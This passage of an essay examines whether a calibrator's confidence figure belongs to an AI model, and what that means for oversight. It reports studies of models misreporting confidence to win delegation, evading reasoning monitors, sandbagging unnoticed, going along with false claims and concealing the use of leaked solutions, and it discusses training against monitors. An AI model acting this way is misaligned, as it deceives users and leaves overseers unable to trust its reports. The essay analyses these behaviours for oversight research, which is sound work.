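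The survey reports mixed results from comparisons of this kind. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour, and it predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical didn't track their own probabilities any better than they tracked other models' probabilities. This second result is closer to the doctor's case, since it also compares a model's stated judgements with the probabilities behind its output.

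### Swapping the calibrator

These experiments all concern the model's uncertainty. To test whether the calibrator's number has a functional role, engineers can change the calibrator and the model separately.

One can first keep the model, the prompts and the random choices fixed, and replace the calibrator with one that shows 40% where the old one showed 70%. If the model's behavior doesn't change, the 70% had no effect on it. One can then restore the old calibrator and increase the model's uncertainty, either by steering the model or by removing a helpful document from the prompt. If the model now abstains or checks more often, its uncertainty affects its behavior. If the displayed confidence also falls, the calibrator is tracking that uncertainty.

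| Arrangement | New calibrator, same model | Same calibrator, changed doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Number goes only to the screen | the model does the same as before | the model acts differently if it uses its doubt |
| Software searches when the number is low | the searches change, and the model reacts only to what they find | both the searches and the model's choices can change |
| Number goes back into the prompt | the model may act differently | the model may react to its doubt, the number or both |

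Kumaran and colleagues' data already settle the first half of the test for their calibrator. Lowering the temperature from 4.1 to 2 after the experiment changes the reported indifference point but none of GPT-4o's abstentions. Wang and colleagues' outside rule is software that acts on a number, the model's own stated confidence. It produced better decisions, but the models themselves would still have answered.

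The last arrangement is the only one in which a calibrator's number can affect the model's own decisions. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told a language model its true chance of doing each task correctly and let it choose what confidence to report to a user, who would then decide whether to delegate the task to it for a fee. On hard tasks, where its chance was low, the model still reported high confidence 56% of the time, and its choices were consistent with how it expected the user to react. A model can therefore use an outside number in its reasoning without reporting its confidence honestly.

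The engineers would also have to check whether a model that acts on a supplied confidence number is uncertain about its answer or just following the number. They could shuffle the numbers, so that an answer the model always gets right comes with "your confidence is 40%" and a guess comes with 90%. If the model looks up the answer it always gets right and leaves the guess unchecked, it is following the number. Maya, the radiologist, would ask where the number came from if a note said she was 40% sure of a cyst she had no doubts about.

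## Can the uncertainty belong to the model and calibrator together?

Maya can ask where a figure came from because it is separate from her own opinion. The doctor at the hospital sees only "B, 70%" on a screen. The model may be far more than 70% sure of B, or have no degree of confidence in it, and the calibrator's curve contains no information about drugs. But perhaps the model and its add-ons together are 70% sure, as an orchestra can play a chord that no single player is playing.

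### One product, one instrument

The doctor uses the model and calibrator as a single product, and she learns from experience how far she can rely on it. If a kitchen scale reads ten grams too high and its owner corrects it with the adjusting screw, we still treat the next reading as the scale's. On this view, the hospital has adjusted its assistant in the same way, and the 70% is the assistant's confidence.

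It is also hard to say where the bare model ends. The weights alone don't produce probabilities. Software applies softmax to the logits, and temperature scaling adds one division before that step. One reason to count softmax as part of the model and the division as an outside addition is that training fitted the weights to softmax at a temperature of 1, and the calibrator's temperature came later. But that is a difference in history, and two systems with different histories can compute exactly the same thing.

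Researchers who study AI agents often look at the whole system too. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a capacity missing from a bare model may appear once engineers add a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such software, argues that developers make agents reliable not only by building larger models but also by moving functions such as memory into lasting structures outside the model that people can inspect. Calibration could be another function that developers move out of the model.

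These arguments make it plausible that a composite system can be calibrated when its model isn't. They don't show that the composite is uncertain about anything, since a program that prints its average accuracy beside every answer is calibrated too.

### Calibration "from outside"

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) take the opposite view in their position paper, *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*. They argue that a language model's stated confidence is just more text, because the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. Engineers can add calibration with temperature scaling or a conformal wrapper, but these methods supply it "from outside". Vandeventer and colleagues compare the usual safeguards around a language model to an exoskeleton, and they think a system that needs one to be safe has the wrong foundation for the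 job.

They advocate what they call Large Quantitative Models, which developers would train directly on a field's records, such as a hospital's test results and outcomes. A language model would only translate people's requests and describe the results. All three declare an affiliation with a company that develops such systems.

They say a language model gets calibration "by addition" and a Large Quantitative Model has it "by construction". Yet their design fits probabilities to held-out data and puts conformal intervals around its predictions, and for both methods they cite the same works they cite for language models. The fitted map counts as inside their system because they define the system to include it. The hospital could also define its assistant as the model plus the curve, so calling the curve "outside" can't settle whose uncertainty it is.

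One part of their design does support the contrast. Their system gives no figure when too few records are relevant to the question, so its uncertainty depends on the evidence about that case. The hospital's curve, by contrast, turns every 95% into 70%, however much the model has learned about the drug.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind*, by Clark and Chalmers, gives the best-known argument that a mind can include things outside the body. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that, like Inga, Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They also imagine a twin of Otto with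 the same body and brain, whose notebook has 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the simplest explanation is that he believes the museum is there.

They list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He endorses what he finds automatically.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

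They aren't sure that the fourth is necessary, because people may acquire some beliefs without noticing.

If the model takes Otto's place, a calibrator whose output appears only on the doctor's screen fails the first three conditions, because the model never consults the number, can't access it and doesn't endorse it. Changing the number wouldn't change the model's behaviour, whereas Otto's twin goes to a different street because his notebook gives a different address.

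Engineers can detach a calibrator from a model, but by Clark and Chalmers's reasoning, this doesn't count against its being part of a mind. They answer the "add-on extra" objection by arguing that if people could plug a memory module into their brains, its work would be part of their thinking while it was plugged in. They require reliable coupling, in which the two parts influence each other. The calibrator never influences the model, which counts against it.

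The philosopher Gertler separates two claims in their argument. One is that outside processing can be part of someone's thinking, as when a person always carries and constantly uses a calculator. The other, more contentious claim is that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. A calibrator is more like the calculator, since it stores no claim about drug B. Even if the model consulted it all the time, a calibrator would therefore be a better candidate for part of the model's thinking than for a store of its beliefs.

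The doctor could also take Otto's place, with the whole product as her notebook. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) doubts that this works, because nobody should endorse a language model's output automatically. On this account, a person who uses a model well consults it without making it part of her mind. That seems right about the answer "drug B" but less clearly so about the 70%. A doctor who always adopts the displayed figure as her own confidence endorses it automatically, and she can still be as careful about the drug as a 70% chance requires. On Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the 70% might then be part of her mind, though the model would not be.

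### Can a system be sure when its parts aren't?

The idea that a whole could have a mental state that its parts lack appears in a debate about whether computers understand language. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself in a locked room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

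The systems reply is that the man in the Chinese room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes this reply as a complaint that Searle's story focuses on the wrong agent. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, so that nothing in the system would be outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

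A calibrator can be moved inside the model in the same way. Suppose the engineers give the model the curve's two fitted numbers and tell it to convert every confidence before writing it down. The model does the arithmetic correctly and writes 70%. If it then does everything else as before, moving the calibrator inside has not made it any less sure of B. Maya also has her record in her head, but she knows what the figure is about and orders a second scan because of it.

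Searle's argument has a gap, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A person who weighs 80 kilos, for example, has a heart that weighs about 300 grams. So the fact that the man in Searle's example doesn't understand Chinese doesn't strictly prove that nothing inside him does. Searle replied that the only reason to think some part of the man understands Chinese is that the right answers come out, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. The same objection is fair against the composite system if the only reason to call it 70% sure is that it displays "70%". A better reason would be something the system does because it is 70% sure.

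Searle would reject even that. He thought we speak metaphorically when we say a thermostat perceives the temperature, and that we find this natural because our tools extend our purposes. On his view, the 70% serves the hospital's purposes, and only people are in doubt about the drug.

### Companies and their spokespersons

People also attribute opinions to companies as a whole. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, explains when this is more than a figure of speech. An agent must represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both representations. Economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents with beliefs and goals. List thinks this is a provisional reason to accept that they really are agents, and he argues that the same conditions can apply to AI systems.

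The test is useful when software acts on the recalibrated number. Suppose the hospital's software sends a question to a pharmacist whenever that number is below 70%. We can explain this without the recalibrated number, because a cut-off of 95% on the raw confidence would send the same questions.

Now suppose the stakes vary. The system gains a point for a right answer and loses one, two or three points for a wrong one, depending on how dangerous the drug is. It should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 50%, 67% or 75%. On the curve that turned 95% into 70% and 60% into 40%, those thresholds are raw confidences of about 77%, 93% and 97%. The raw cut-offs look odd on their own, but the calibrated ones follow directly from the penalties. A behaviourist could reasonably describe this system as 70% sure of B, even though the model inside it stated 95%.

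Philip Pettit, who developed an account of group agents with List, gives conditions that are harder for such a system to meet. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) says that an agent pursues its goals flexibly in different circumstances. A sunflower that turns towards the sun doesn't qualify, but a robot that can stand up fallen bottles of any size, anywhere on a table, does. The hospital's software adapts to the stakes but can only answer or refer, so it falls somewhere between the two.

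Pettit also requires the human members of a group to go along with it intentionally, though not necessarily willingly. A model and a calibration curve don't do this. But Pettit allows that cells form an animal and bees form a hive without doing it either, so a model and curve together might be more like an organism than a company.

His account of spokespersons applies more directly. When a group authorises someone to speak for it, that person's words create the group's opinions rather than describe them, because the members then act on those words. If a company's spokesperson announces that the company considers a product unsafe, for example, the staff stop selling it. A dashboard figure has no such effect on the model, because the model never receives it.

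### A probability that no expert holds

Similarly, when statisticians combine expert opinions, the result may be a probability that none of the experts believes. *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) describes a method in which analysts score experts on questions with known answers and give the better ones more weight. If one expert gives an event 90% with a weight of 0.75, and another gives it 50% with a weight of 0.25, the pooled probability is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 80%.

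Ideally, the experts should have no valid argument against the pooled probability, even if they don't recognise it as their own. The risk analyst Roger Cooke, who developed this method, calls the result a rational consensus. The pooled opinion can have its own track record, as if it came from a "virtual" expert.

The hospital could apply the same test to its 70%, which would be a reasonable number to display if nothing in the model gives a valid reason to change it. But suppose some of the answers marked 95% are much more likely to be right than others, and the model's activations show which. The activations would then give a valid reason to change the 70%, but the displayed number couldn't reflect it. In the experiments on competition mathematics, probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did, which is evidence that such unused information exists.

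A number can be free of valid objections without being anyone's belief. Analysts publish the 80% as the result of their method, and they would be wrong to write that either expert was 80% sure.

### Reports, displays and promises

When the doctor reads "I am 70% sure", the statement could be honest or true in three ways. It could be a sincere report, where the speaker has a credence of about 70% and means to express it. A sincere report can still be badly calibrated, like the gambler's. It could be an accurate display, one of a set of figures that match how often the answers are right, which requires no belief. Or it could stand for a developer's assertion that answers marked 70% are right about 70% of the time, which the people who made it can be held to.

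A vendor might advertise an assistant that "knows when it is unsure" when its confidence figures come entirely from an external recalibration curve. The displayed confidence could be accurate even though the advertisement was false.

Suppose someone at the vendor rigs the number so that every answer shows at least 90%. Lying requires asserting something one believes to be false, so who is lying depends on who makes the assertion, what they believe, and how the engineers connect the calibrator to the model.

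| Where the number goes | What acts on it besides the doctor | Could "I am 70% sure" be sincere? | Who deceives the doctor if someone rigs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a dashboard | nothing | no | the people behind the display |
| Into rewritten sentences | nothing, unless the model later reads them | not as the model's report | the people who control the rewriting |
| To software that blocks answers | the software | only if the whole system has credences | the people who rigged it |
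| Into the model's prompt | the model, if it adopts the number | yes, if it adopts the number | the people who rigged it, or the model if it knows better |
| Into the weights | the model, if its conduct follows | yes, after suitable training | the developer, and possibly the model |

### A number on the dashboard

With a dashboard, the number comes from the people who built and run the display. If the software prints "I am 70% sure", an engineer wrote that sentence with a blank for the figure, and nothing has the credence that the sentence expresses. The number can still be accurate, and the vendor's promise about it can be true. If someone rigs the number, that person deceives the doctor, and the vendor lies too if its managers know. The model has not lied, because its own text hasn't changed.

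The hospital can take responsibility for the 70% on the doctor's screen, but the model can't, because it never receives the number. Someone might reasonably object that the doctor asked the assistant, so whatever appears on the screen is the assistant's reply, just as a bank's letter is the bank's even if the clerk who made the decision never saw the paragraph that the legal department added. But this comparison mainly shows that an institution can be responsible for the number. The bank has to honour the added paragraph, and it can because its staff will act on it. Similarly, the hospital can have a pharmacist check answers like this one.

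### A rewritten sentence

The calibrator can also change the model's words, as in the system Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) built in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. They drew 20 responses to each question from a model, grouped them by meaning and took the first response from the largest group. They estimated that response's confidence from how confident the wording sounded, from the token probabilities or from the size of the group. They then corrected the estimate with a Platt map fitted to answers marked right or wrong.

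To turn the corrected estimate back into words, the researchers first measured how confident each hedging phrase sounds. A language model put each phrase into simple sentences like "The neighbour is home", and three small models rated how confident each sentence sounded, giving up to 180 ratings per phrase. For each answer, the system found the five phrases whose ratings best matched the corrected confidence. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, then rewrote the answer with those phrases as a guide. If the original answer was "Drug B is the right choice" and the corrected confidence was 70%, the doctor might read "Drug B is probably the right choice".

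Across three question sets and five models, the rewriting lowered the wording's calibration error by up to 58% when the map came from the same question set. Small models rated the wording, but their ratings correlated with people's at about 0.85 on a separate test.

Yeh and colleagues also report large gains in what they call faithfulness, but they don't use the word as *MetaFaith* does. They measure how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right. They represent readers' impressions as a distribution over probabilities, with an average and a concentration that reflects how closely the readers agree. Then they add the outcome as one more observation and compute

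Faithfulness Divergence = concentration × distance between the new and old distributions

where the distance is Kullback–Leibler divergence and a lower result is better. With a concentration of 20, a phrase that readers take to mean 70% scores 0.21 if the answer is right and 1.12 if it is wrong. If 70% of such answers are right, the average is 0.48. A phrase that readers take to mean 60% would average 0.45 on the same answers, so the measure slightly favours too much hedging. Yeh and colleagues intend it as a diagnostic rather than as a target for training. More importantly for honesty, it compares the words only with the outcome. A sentence can score well without matching anything that the model believes.

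The rewritten "probably" is therefore not the first model's report, because its level comes from the marked answers and another model chose the word. The rewrite also changes the claim, since someone who says "B is right" takes a greater risk of being wrong than someone who says "B is probably right". Yet the prompt used by Yeh and colleagues introduces the original response with "My answer to the question is" and tells the rewriting model to preserve its meaning, because "we are only adjusting the tone". The rewriting model, GPT-OSS-20B, was also one of the five tested models, so in that case it rewrote its own answers. Even then, its task was to match a list of phrases, and nobody asked it whether it agreed.

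If someone rigged the system to replace "probably" with "certainly", they would misrepresent the original model's answer. The rewriting model would be following an instruction about style and might have no view of the drug.

We treat a letter as the signer's even when an assistant wrote it, and Clark and Chalmers suggest that someone's beliefs could be embodied partly in a secretary. But a signer can read the letter first and has to act consistently with it afterwards. A model could partly meet these conditions if the conversation record keeps the calibrator's rewritten sentence. When the doctor asks her next question, the model would read "Drug B is probably the right choice" as its own earlier reply and continue from there. If the engineers keep the original instead, the model will continue from "Drug B is the right choice" while the doctor remembers the "probably".

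### A blocked answer

If software blocks the answer and sends the question to a pharmacist, the screen might show "I'm not sure enough to answer this". An engineer probably wrote that sentence too, but now the software has acted on the calibrated number. If the stakes vary, that number may also best explain what the system does. Among designs in which the model never sees the number, this one gives the composite its best claim to be 70% sure. On a behaviourist view, "the system is 70% sure" could then be true, and the "I" could refer to the system.

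However, acting on a number isn't enough to make a system uncertain, since a smoke alarm does that without doubting that the house is safe. The hospital system's only goals are the penalties an engineer typed in, and a few lines of code explain all its decisions. List's argument is much weaker when such a simple explanation is available. The system's "70% sure" is probably best read as a useful description of its decisions rather than a sincere report.

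If someone rigs the calibration curve itself, the software treats the answers as 90% safe and lets them through. The system's number and its behavior still agree, so it is more like Otto's twin, who acts on a wrong address in his notebook, than like a liar. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something another person had secretly written in his notebook, and they leave the answer open. If he did believe it and told a friend the wrong street, he would be mistaken, and the person who changed the notebook would have deceived them both.

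But someone could rig only the display, so that the software still used 70% when checking answers while the doctor saw 90%. A company might similarly assure its customers that a product is safe while quietly insuring itself against their claims. We would say that the company lied, although particular people made the decision. With the rigged display, the product as a whole comes closer to lying than in any other design in which the model is unaware of the number. Still, the vendor's staff set both figures, and only they could have intended to mislead the doctor.

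### A number in the prompt

Once the software puts "calibrated confidence: 70%" into the model's context, the calibrator can become something like Otto's notebook. The model can easily consult it every time, but it is harder to establish whether the model endorses the number. *The Library Theorem* (2026), a paper on models that use an indexed store of files, argues that an outside store extends a system only if the model consults it and treats it as authoritative. A model that ignores the store because it "already knows" the answer remains a closed system. A model that prints 70% in its reply and then plans the treatment as if B were certain would be ignoring the number in the same way.

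If the model does adopt the number, "I am 70% sure" can be a sincere report, provided the model can have credences at all. The number can come from outside the model, just as Maya's came from biopsies. Similarly, in one method for eliciting expert opinions that Hanea and Nane describe, experts make private estimates, see everyone's estimates without names, discuss them and may then privately change their own. An expert who changes from 90% to 70% after the discussion actually holds the new opinion.

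Language models tend to follow their prompts. A model that would repeat any number in its context has no opinion about the drug, and it seems to meet Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic endorsement. But even Otto would hesitate if his notebook placed the museum on the Moon. He usually endorses its entries automatically because they fit with his other beliefs. So a model that had adopted the calibrator's numbers would normally accept them but question one that clashed with strong evidence. Engineers can test this by shuffling the numbers.

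If someone rigs the number and the model adopts the false 90%, the model passes on the mistake in good faith, like a doctor who trusted a falsified laboratory result. The model can be suspected of deception only if it has reason to think the number is wrong, or if it receives 70% and reports 90%. The model in *The Confidence Game* often did something like the latter.

### A calibrator inside the weights

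In many models, the last step multiplies the activations by a table of weights to get the logits. Dividing every number in that table by the fitted temperature divides every logit by it too. An engineer could therefore easily merge temperature scaling into the model, and removing it would then require changing the weights.

Merging the temperature into the model's weights hardly makes the calibrated confidence the model's own. If the software always picks the most probable token, the merged model will write the same text as before. If the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the model's answers will vary more, but it won't have learned anything about when it is wrong. Just as Searle's man can memorise all the rules without understanding Chinese, a model can have a temperature in its weights without being any less sure.

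Training is different because it can connect the correction to what the model does, and a model trained on its own right and wrong answers could sincerely report 70%. Someone who favours the composite might object that this gives too much importance to training, because Clark and Chalmers would see no reason to credit only one of the two systems with the uncertainty if a model with an outside calibrator and a trained model gave the same number and took the same actions in every situation. That seems right, but a calibrator that only changes a number on a screen doesn't produce the same actions. The two are equivalent only if the calibrator's number also affects everything that the trained model's uncertainty would affect.

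A developer could also rig the training by rewarding "90%" after every answer, right or wrong. If the model then stopped checking doubtful answers, its behavior would fit the 90%. Its report might be sincere, and the developer would have deceived both the model and the doctor. If the model still looked up doubtful answers while writing "90%", its report would no longer match the state that guided its behavior, and it would be more justified to call the model the liar than in any of the other designs.

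Even so, the model might write "90%" out of habit, the way people answer "fine, thanks" when asked how they are. Evidence that it meant to mislead would have to come from variation in its statements, such as writing "90%" to users who were deciding whether to rely on it but lower numbers when nothing depended on the answer.

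## When does the difference matter for oversight and trust?

A doctor deciding about a single prescription can usually ignore whose uncertainty the confidence figure on her screen expresses. Suppose a pharmacist's check costs the hospital £20, and a wrong drug costs £200 on average in extra treatment. A check is then worth paying for when the chance of a mistake is above 10%. At 95% confidence the expected loss without a check is £10, so she should go ahead, but at 70% it is £60, so she should ask the pharmacist. If answers displayed at 70% are right 70% of the time, and this question is like those in the log, that advice is good whether the 70% comes from the model, a curve with two constants or a clerk looking up past results.

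An outside calibrator has advantages over a model that corrects itself. An inspector can ask for the log, fit the curve again and see whether she gets the same two constants. She can also try the curve on marked answers the engineers never used. If calibration is trained into the model's weights, she has to question the model itself, which may behave differently when it recognises a test than when it is talking to a doctor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's newest flagship model, lists such awareness among the limits of its alignment tests. The curve also works whether or not the model is sincere, because the engineers fit it to outcomes.

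All of this assumes that the questions, the model and the doctor's use of the number haven't changed much since the engineers fitted the curve.

### Harder conditions than the log

Ferdous (July 2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested what happens to a fitted temperature when image quality drops. Qwen2-VL, an open model with 2 billion parameters, identified the dish in each of 100 photographs from four options and stated its confidence. Ferdous then degraded the photographs in six ways, including compression, glare and low light, at three levels each, giving 18 degraded conditions.

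On the clean photographs, the model was right 99% of the time with about 90% confidence, so it was slightly underconfident. A temperature of 0.50, fitted on separate clean photographs, doubles the log-odds and raises 90% confidence to about 99%. When Ferdous applied the same temperature to the degraded photographs, the ECE fell in 13 of the 18 conditions and rose in the other five.

| Condition | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
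|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| Heavy compression | 95% | 0.112 | 0.028 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.055 | 0.116 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.650 | 0.756 |

In severe low light the model did no better than guessing, but its confidence was still about 87%, and temperature scaling raised it to about 98%. The expected calibration error (ECE) grew because the temperature was fitted on images where the model was underconfident, so it kept raising confidence even when that confidence was already far too high. Ferdous attributes the growth to the nearly constant signal, but that alone wouldn't make the error grow. ECE fell in every condition where accuracy stayed at 95% or above, and all five conditions in which it rose had an accuracy of 93% or less.

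The model's own uncertainty would not have helped the user here. Its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well in most conditions, but in severe low light their AUROC was 0.62, with a margin of error that included chance, and their average had hardly changed. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model. The study is small. Ferdous calls the advantage of token probabilities over stated confidence statistically robust in four conditions, but the model made only one mistake in each of them. The advantage was also large in some conditions with more mistakes, such as severe glare.

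An old recalibration map can also keep helping after the inputs change. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), putting a decision model's input text into capital letters lowered its accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. A map fitted on ordinary text brought the ECE back down to 0.169, and one fitted on the altered text would have brought it to 0.116. The old map probably helped because the model was overconfident on both kinds of text, so lowering its confidence was right for both.

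Sometimes only the mixture of cases changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a filter for unsafe posts, fitted when 20% of posts were unsafe and used when 35% are. If unsafe posts look the same as before and have only become more common, each prediction needs the same addition to its log-odds:

ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65) − ln(0.20 ÷ 0.80) = 0.77

A prediction of 80% should therefore become 90%. The guide cites evidence that about 50 newly marked examples can restore most of the lost calibration, but someone has to notice the change and mark them.

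There is no track record for questions about a drug approved last month, but the curve still shows 70% because its only input is the model's 95%. Conformal sets have a similar weakness, since their guarantee assumes that new questions resemble old ones. Only the model processes the question itself, so if its confidence doesn't reflect the drug's unfamiliarity, nothing else in the system will. Engineers could hide the number when the log holds few similar questions, but they would need a separate way to judge similarity. For some questions, such as which line of research will have succeeded in ten years, nobody can mark the answers in time to fit a curve. An overseer then has only the model's own estimate, which can be very unreliable, as ChatGPT's estimates for open conjectures show.

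### After the model changes

The recalibration curve is fitted to one model. Suppose the vendor replaces the hospital's model with a better one that is right 95% of the time when it writes "95%". The old curve still turns this into 70%, and the doctor sends sound answers to the pharmacist. If the new model is worse and is right only half the time when it writes "95%", the screen still shows 70%.

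The hospital may not know that the model has changed. *Do It Right!* (2026), a guide to building language software for clinical use, notes that companies that host models update and replace them on their own schedules, so the logs should record the exact version that produced each answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that an unannounced replacement invalidates the record even if the model's public name stays the same. It advises repeating the calibration whenever the subject, response format or model generation changes.

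Parts of a system other than the model's weights can also change. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) includes system prompts, retrieved documents, filters and request routing in what an assessment covers. Routing is a concern with current products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, explains that a classifier can stop Fable from continuing a conversation and pass the conversation to a less capable model. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 took over when a biology safeguard was triggered. If a doctor's question about a toxin triggered such a safeguard by mistake, a calibrator fitted to Fable's answers would be correcting the confidence of Opus.

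Refitting the curve on a schedule isn't a complete answer. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested this on models that predict whether people will click on advertisements. Refitting on recent data made the probabilities worse in a third of 48 cases, often because the hours used for fitting were a poor guide to the next day, and the engineers could find this out only afterwards. Advertising data change faster than medical data, but a hospital that refitted its curve every week on a few dozen answers would face a similar risk.

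### When the model acts alone

Suppose a hospital lets a model book tests, order drugs and update records, but the calibrator adjusts only the confidence attached to answers shown to doctors. Before each action, the model decides whether to go ahead or ask first. If it goes ahead with ten independent steps, each of which it judges to be 95% safe, it should expect all ten to go well about 60% of the time. If each step is actually 70% safe, the chance is under 3%. The calibrator doesn't correct this overconfidence because it isn't applied to the model's estimates for these steps.

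Engineers could run a calibrator before every action and have software stop the risky ones. They would need a log of labeled actions, since a model's accuracy on questions about drugs is a poor guide to whether it can safely change a record. They would also have to foresee which actions need checking. For any they miss, safety depends on whether the model acts on its own doubt, and in experiments that penalize wrong answers, models often don't.

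An outside instruction can help determine when an agent stops to ask the user. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with and without such an instruction, called a confirmation policy.

| Share of tasks with a harmful or unauthorised outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy removed more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's bad outcomes and made little difference to Astra's. Someone who deploys Sol without the policy, or in a situation it doesn't cover, should expect far more bad outcomes than the 8.0% suggests. An overseer would likewise want to see a model's confidence results both with and without external recalibration.

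### Training against the monitor

Savage's worry about experts who adjust their numbers to offset a correction becomes a practical problem when developers train a model on the signal they use to monitor it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and a probe flags 300 answers as doubtful, 200 of them wrong. The developers then reward the model for answers the probe doesn't flag, and afterwards the probe flags only 20.

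The number of flags may have fallen because the model learned to give better answers, or because training shifted its activations so that the probe no longer gives wrong answers low confidence. If accuracy hasn't changed, at least 280 wrong answers now pass without a flag, compared with 100 before. The number of flags would be the same in both cases, so the developers need newly graded answers to tell them apart. They can refit the probe, but if training has erased the difference between right and wrong answers in the activations, the new probe will give every answer about 70% confidence.

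Guo and colleagues' training avoided this problem because the reward depended on whether answers were right, not on a monitor's reading. If developers refit a recalibration map after each round of training, its confidence levels also stay accurate.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning face a related problem. OpenAI reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it performed badly on purpose without the monitors noticing. OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to evade them, so the results are much better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do. An overseer who relies on any signal from inside the model has to allow for both its ability to evade monitoring and its tendency to do so.

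### Why a calibrated display doesn't show candour

The curve works the same way whether or not the model is sincere, so it is useful to the doctor but gives no evidence that the model is honest. For example, a model might be 90% sure of its easy answers and 30% sure of its hard ones, and be right at those rates, but mislead its users by stating 30% for the easy answers and 90% for the hard ones. Platt scaling with a slope of −1 and a shift of 1.35 swaps the two numbers back. Users then see the same perfectly calibrated confidence they would see from an honest model.

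An overseer who took this display as a sign of candour would first make the mistake of trusting statements that no calibrator adjusts. For example, the model may write "I checked this dose against the national guideline", but the hospital's log doesn't record whether it did. Anthropic's tests show that a model can be more accurate than others without being more honest. Mythos 5.1 scored higher on closed-book factual questions than every other Claude model except Mythos 5, but it was less honest than other recent Claude models on the MASK test of honesty under pressure. When a system prompt steered it towards a conspiracy theory, it recognised in its reasoning that the claim was false, but went along because it judged that the response would do little harm.

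Anthropic also tested for answers that are right for the wrong reasons. It gave models coding tasks with the solution left somewhere in the files, and 70.1% of the time Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user. These answers would appear as successes in a log that records only whether the code works, and a calibrator fitted to that log would raise the displayed confidence.

Averages can also hide rare deception. If a model gives 10,000 answers that are displayed with 70% confidence, and deliberately gets 20 wrong that it would otherwise have got right, their accuracy falls from 70% to 69.8%. No calibration test would detect this, although those 20 might be the only answers the overseer cared about. An overseer could also make the opposite mistake and suspect deception when the display has become unreliable only because an update left the recalibration curve out of date.

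### How people use the number

People respond to displayed confidence, and they rarely know where it comes from. In an experiment on breast cancer care, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that low AI confidence reduced clinicians' trust and agreement and slowed diagnosis, while high confidence raised trust slightly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7 after seeing an AI's advice. The AI's displayed certainty affected these ratings more than whether its advice was right, though both effects were small. Ratings were about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, and about 0.14 points higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong.

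It is less clear whether showing confidence leads to better decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study in which advice led to more accurate diagnoses when it came with confidence scores. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier work in which showing a model's confidence helped people judge how far to trust it, but did not by itself improve the decisions they made with it. In one study it describes, people made better decisions when the AI was presented as more confident than it was. A plausible reason is that people give advice too little weight, which inflated confidence offsets.

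That result could tempt a company to tune the displayed number until users make the best decisions, even though the number would then no longer match the rate at which answers are right. The hospital might welcome the better decisions, but the company would have deliberately misled a doctor who reads "90%" as a frequency. The result also means that providers have to measure reliance separately from calibration, as *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues.

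Doctors may also correct a model's reported confidence themselves. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants had to learn over repeated rounds to use an AI's reported confidence alone to predict whether it was right. A doctor who has worked with the hospital's model for a year may similarly have learned that its "95%" means about 70%. If the hospital then adds a calibrator without telling her, she will discount the corrected 70% again. The curve that turns 95% into 70% also turns 70% into 45%, so she may reject an answer that is more likely right than wrong.

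### What the laboratories publish

System cards for new models report much more about wrong answers than about confidence. Anthropic measured factual accuracy with AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that a model answers without looking anything up. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

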